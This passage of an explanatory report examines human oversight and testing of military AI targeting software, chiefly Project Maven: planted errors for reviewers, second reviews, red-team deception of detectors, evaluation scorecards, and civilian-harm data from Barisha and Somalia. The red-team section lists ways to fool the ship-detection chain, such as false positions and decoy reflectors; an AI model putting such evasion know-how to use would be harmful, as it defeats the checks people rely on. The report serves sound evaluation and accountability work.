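**Planted errors** are known mistakes that supervisors insert to see whether reviewers catch them. They also keep reviewers used to finding errors. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images that resembled baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports do something similar by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

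Planted errors may teach reviewers to distrust a good system. Many of the Australian trainees said that after seeing the AI make one mistake, they no longer trusted its labels. Supervisors can reduce this risk by revealing each planted error soon afterwards and reporting the software's real accuracy separately. They also have to keep planted targets out of any list that could lead to a strike, because test data can reach live systems, as it did in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

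**An independent second review** has the best support in principle. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 research review, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and work independently, together they miss 4%. If the second sees the first's approval and copies it half the time, they miss 12%.

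A second review also doubles the reviewing time each target needs. If the commander splits the same 500 hours between two reviewers per target, each has 15 minutes. At the 50% catch rate assumed above, two independent quick checks find 75% of the errors, slightly fewer than the 80% that one proper check finds. A second reviewer improves the result only if the commander adds staff or reserves the extra check for the riskiest targets.

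**Training** may help, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But in the survey of 9,000 people, those with a little background in AI changed their answers most often, which is a reason to test training before relying on it. The cadets' response to the adviser's test record suggests that training could be more specific than a general course. A commander could tell officers how often their version of the software has been right on the same kind of target in the same kind of terrain.

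**Explanations** have the most mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, more information made participants more willing to accept the software's advice, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that the added information also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Language models add to the risk. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative.

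An explanation is more useful if the officer can check it. An officer is likely to just accept "this ship resembles earlier saboteurs", but can check "this ship slowed to walking pace above the cable shortly before three" against the radar track, which may show otherwise. Before buying an explanation feature, a force should test it on both right and wrong recommendations. If it increases approval of both equally, it has made the software more persuasive without improving officers' judgement.

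Someone also has to record what happens when staff and software disagree. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as they already report accidents. If that officer later finds out whether the staff or the software was right each time, the unit can tell whether its staff trust the software too much or too little. The record should include things that people noticed but the software never flagged, because a log of accepted and rejected advice leaves out whatever the software missed.

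## Testing whether the system improves results

A unit can use its log to work out how often its staff were right to overrule the software, but not whether they would have decided better without it. Testing that requires comparing people who use the system with people who do the same job without it, on cases where the testers know the right answer.

### From single links to the whole chain

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides military AI testing into four areas: the model alone, the model inside the larger system, the people who use it, and the whole system under realistic mission conditions. The areas overlap, and realistic tests should begin during development.

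In the *Corvina*'s strait, testers could give the image model satellite pictures that weren't used to train it and count the ships it misses. They could feed the fusion software reports from ships whose true routes are on record and count how often it swaps their identities. They could test the alert rule by replaying a month of traffic with a few staged saboteurs. They could compare every statement in a language model's draft with the original records.

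Good results on each link don't guarantee a good result overall. Suppose the model detects 90% of hostile ships and the fusion software attaches 95% of those detections to the right track. The officer reads 90% of the resulting alerts in time and makes the right decision on 90% of those. If the failures are independent, the chain handles

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 69%

of hostile ships correctly. A better detector that finds 95% would raise this to 73%, but an officer who read every alert would raise it to 77%. The links also affect each other, since a more sensitive detector may produce so many alerts that the officer reads fewer of them. The Department of Defense therefore recommends adding AI components to a system step by step and testing after each addition.

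To test the whole chain, organisers could put 24 ordinary watch crews through two simulated nights each. Half would use the system on the first night and half on the second, so that practice favours neither condition. Crews without the system would use their present tools, because the system has to improve on those. The people grading the decisions shouldn't know whether a crew had the system. The Pentagon's guidance is to assess training on representative users instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, and to check that people still understand the information when their workload rises sharply.

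The test also has to be large enough. If crews get 10% of decisions wrong without the system and 5% wrong with it, the organisers need about 430 decisions made with the system and 430 made without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more if decisions by the same crew tend to be right or wrong together.

### Unfamiliar conditions and an active opponent

If test data are too similar to the training data, the Department of Defense explains, the result won't apply to conditions the model wasn't trained on, but if they are too different, the model may fail without testers learning much. Testers can increase the difference in steps, for example by moving from the same strait in another season to a different strait and then to a sea with other types of ship. They can see where performance drops, as it did for the vehicle detectors described earlier when the terrain changed.

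The buyer's testers should keep the final test data from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to them. Contracts can hinder independent testing. Under standard American purchasing rules, the government by default doesn't pay for data, and the usual clauses on "data" and "software" may not cover training data or the model itself. A buyer who wants an independent test has to write the access its testers need into the contract before signing.

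Testing the system against deception requires a red team with a budget, time to prepare and a reason to win. In the strait, the team could broadcast false positions, tow a radar reflector that looks like a ship, or make ten harmless stops above the cable before staging the attack. In some runs it should know the alert rules, since a real enemy may learn them. The organisers can also add failures that can happen without an enemy, such as an hour without satellite data or a building record that is ten years out of date.

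Live exercises of this kind are expensive, so testers also use simulation. The guidebook quotes a Defense Science Board study that recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation, then using real tests to check the extreme ones. But a simulation may omit a real-world feature that people consider irrelevant but the model relies on. For instance, simulated waves that are too regular could make a poor ship detector look excellent.

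Test results also go out of date as the enemy, the equipment and the software change. The Department of Defense recommends measuring performance continuously after deployment and deciding in advance how far it can fall before somebody intervenes. Maven has had dozens of changes since the Minab strike, so a test from January 2026 would not cover the version in use now.

### A scorecard

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
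|---|---|---|
| Misses | Stage real cases, or compare the output with a source the software doesn't use | With no misses in 20 staged cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% |
| False alarms per day | Run the system on ordinary traffic for weeks and check every alert | A short trial with many targets hides the daily load |
| Age of data | Measure the time since the observation behind each recommendation, and report the oldest tenth as well as the average | A recent review date can hide an old image |
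| Calibration of confidence scores | Group alerts by stated probability and count how many in each group were real | The average can be right when every group is wrong |
| Time to a decision | Measure from the event itself to the order, including all checks | The time falls if people skip checks |
| Wrong decisions with and without the system | Compare crews under both conditions, counting failures to act as well as wrong actions | The error rate can fall while the number of errors rises |

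A system's probabilities can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 100 alerts a probability of 90% and another 100 a probability of 10%, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second turn out to be real threats. The average stated probability is 50%, and half the alerts are real. But an officer who trusted these probabilities would be much too confident about the first group and would dismiss the second, including its 40 real threats.

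The scorecard leaves out overall accuracy for the reason given in the first section. The Department of Defense also cautions against the F1 score, a popular measure that gives equal weight to precision and the share of real cases found. A command that considers a cut cable 99 times as bad as a wasted flight should therefore not use F1 to choose its software.

Each function needs its own measures of success. Defense One reports that the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets, and success at finding spare parts is no evidence that the system identifies buildings correctly.

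Officials more often publish the number of targets struck or the minutes saved, neither of which measures accuracy. A strike on a school that the database wrongly lists as a naval base counts toward the total just as a strike on a real naval base does. Skipping the search for newer images would save minutes on every target, but it could leave such errors undetected.

The number of wrong strikes can rise even as the error rate falls, so evaluators need to report both. If a headquarters strikes 100 targets a day and 2% are wrong, it makes two wrong strikes a day. If software helps it strike 300 a day with an error rate of 1%, it makes three.

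### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home with two friends. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

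Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. If her account is right, a test of the detector alone would have scored the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle. The dispute is over whether the people in it were a threat, which an object detector can't establish. On Barakat's account, a test of the whole chain would have recorded a wrong decision that probably would not have happened without the software.

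One strike doesn't show how often this happens. Maven may also have found vehicles that did carry fighters, in cases nobody has published.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also looks for a pattern across many strikes, in an article The Intercept published with Airwars on 18 November 2026. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson, Maven's models arrived at the Baledogle air base there in December 2017, and the article compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

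| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim that Maven caused the increase. He writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

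The increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That explains 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the other 19 come from the higher rate per strike. Maven could have caused part of the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets.

The change in the share of harmful strikes is weaker evidence than it looks. The two shares are one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

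American strike rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the standard of proof for choosing targets had changed dramatically. US Africa Command told The Intercept (2019) that his description of the standards was inaccurate, but refused to give details. Amnesty International (2019) found that the annual rate of strikes had tripled since April 2017, so the escalation began about eight months before Maven arrived. Shabibi adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military used private contractors more.

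The new rules therefore applied to the last part of the "before" period as well as all of the "after" period. Splitting the data into three periods would help: before April 2017, from April to December 2017, and after Maven's arrival. Maven could not have caused any change between the first two. However, the middle period is short, and a difference between the second and third could still come from the fighting on the ground.

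A real benefit would probably not be detectable in these data either. Suppose Maven supported half of the 153 strikes and reduced the share of those that harmed civilians from 20% to 14%. The overall share would fall to 17%, or 26 harmful strikes instead of 31, a difference well within normal variation. The data provide no evidence that Maven either reduced or increased harm.

The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* cautions that Airwars' broad inclusion criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. That range covers only declared or likely American actions with reports that Airwars rated as fair or the military had confirmed. The two periods in the new analysis add up to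 at least 104 deaths, more than the low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign. The analysis probably includes less certain incidents, or Airwars has revised its records.

The military's own count is no better as a test of Maven, because the same archived page lists only five deaths that American forces have confirmed. In 2018 Africa Command tracked 14 allegations and judged two credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be classifying all men of military age killed in strikes as combatants. Independent checks have since become harder. DeCamp (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and that it has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026.

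### Strikes with no record of the software's role

The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported is still classified, according to the version of Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) on Airwars' site. Declassifying it might not be enough to show whether Maven improved results. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces hit more than 85 targets in the two countries. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

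A spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second statement is correct, the military can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, even in secret.

The missing record would be simple to create. Staff could record in each strike file which software version they used, whether it found the target or only ranked it, and what people checked afterwards. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and staff could start by copying that notice into the strike file.

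### The military's case for accuracy

Such software could reduce mistakes because it doesn't get tired and can compare a target with more records than an analyst has time to open. It can also give people more time to check targets, provided commanders don't use all the time saved to strike more of them. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

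The published evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed," Moore told Bloomberg after the 2024 strikes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the geospatial agency, pointed to the 20-person targeting cell and the thousand decisions an hour mentioned earlier. The best published result on quality comes from the DASH experiments, in which one AI tool produced a larger share of workable plans than crews did. Those experiments tested planning, not whether the database described targets correctly. The military has not published a comparison of wrong strikes with and without Maven.

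The military has a reason to keep detailed error rates secret, since an enemy who knows that snow confuses the detector can wait for snow. But an overall error rate for reviewed strikes, with and without Maven, would give an enemy little help in deceiving the system. It would also support the military's case better than another total of targets struck.

### Who tests in the United States

The guidebook gives test teams guidance on developmental testing, which engineers and government testers do while a system is being built. The first edition leaves emerging questions about generative AI, including language models, to later editions. When it came out in February 2025, the Pentagon had not yet published procedures for validating machine-learning models under its general policy on models and data.

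The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether systems work for ordinary troops in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture and an older command-and-control system, but lists none on Maven among its Pentagon-wide or Army programmes. This may be because the order to make Maven a program of record came in March 2026, after the fiscal year had ended, although Maven already had tens of thousands of users by then. A classified assessment may exist, but no independent operational test of Maven appears to be public.

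The office also lacks some of the resources it would need to test a system across all five domains. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, calls for realistic networks that connect sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It also calls for more radio emitters to imitate a crowded battlefield, and dummy enemy vehicles with the right camouflage and decoys. Cyber ranges need harmless traffic as well as attacks, because testers can't measure false alarms without it. The Navy needs a mobile target that behaves like a diesel-electric submarine.

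Test staff are also in short supply. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) named a trained workforce as one of four conditions for better testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to drop any work not required by law and cut its civilian staff. His memo left the office with 46 posts, about half the previous number. DOT&E has since written that testing AI requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis, and that it plans to study the gaps left by recent cuts across the Pentagon's test workforce.

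GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the effects of the reorganisation, which has changed oversight of 173 weapon programmes, according to Legis1. The auditors found that the push to field weapons faster risks outpacing the office meant to catch their problems, Military Times (2026) reports. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

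GAO made no formal recommendations this time, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. It also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, since the office relies on one that a contractor manages. A shared store would let testers of software like Maven rerun old cases on each new version. In a separate audit of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including continuous user input. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

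### Britain and NATO

Britain relies more on the organisations that own and use each system. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, makes them responsible for testing AI throughout its life and requires them to appoint senior officers to answer for its use. Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E, which is legally required to give Congress its own assessment of major weapons. The people responsible for testing in Britain know the system well, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

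NATO's public milestone for its version of Maven, full technical capability in June 2026, is about whether the system is in place and working. The alliance does not seem to have published error rates or a comparison of headquarters with and without the system. It could test its next major update by giving the new functions to headquarters in random order. For a few months, some headquarters would have the new functions while others did the same work with the old version, and NATO could compare how many mistakes each group made.
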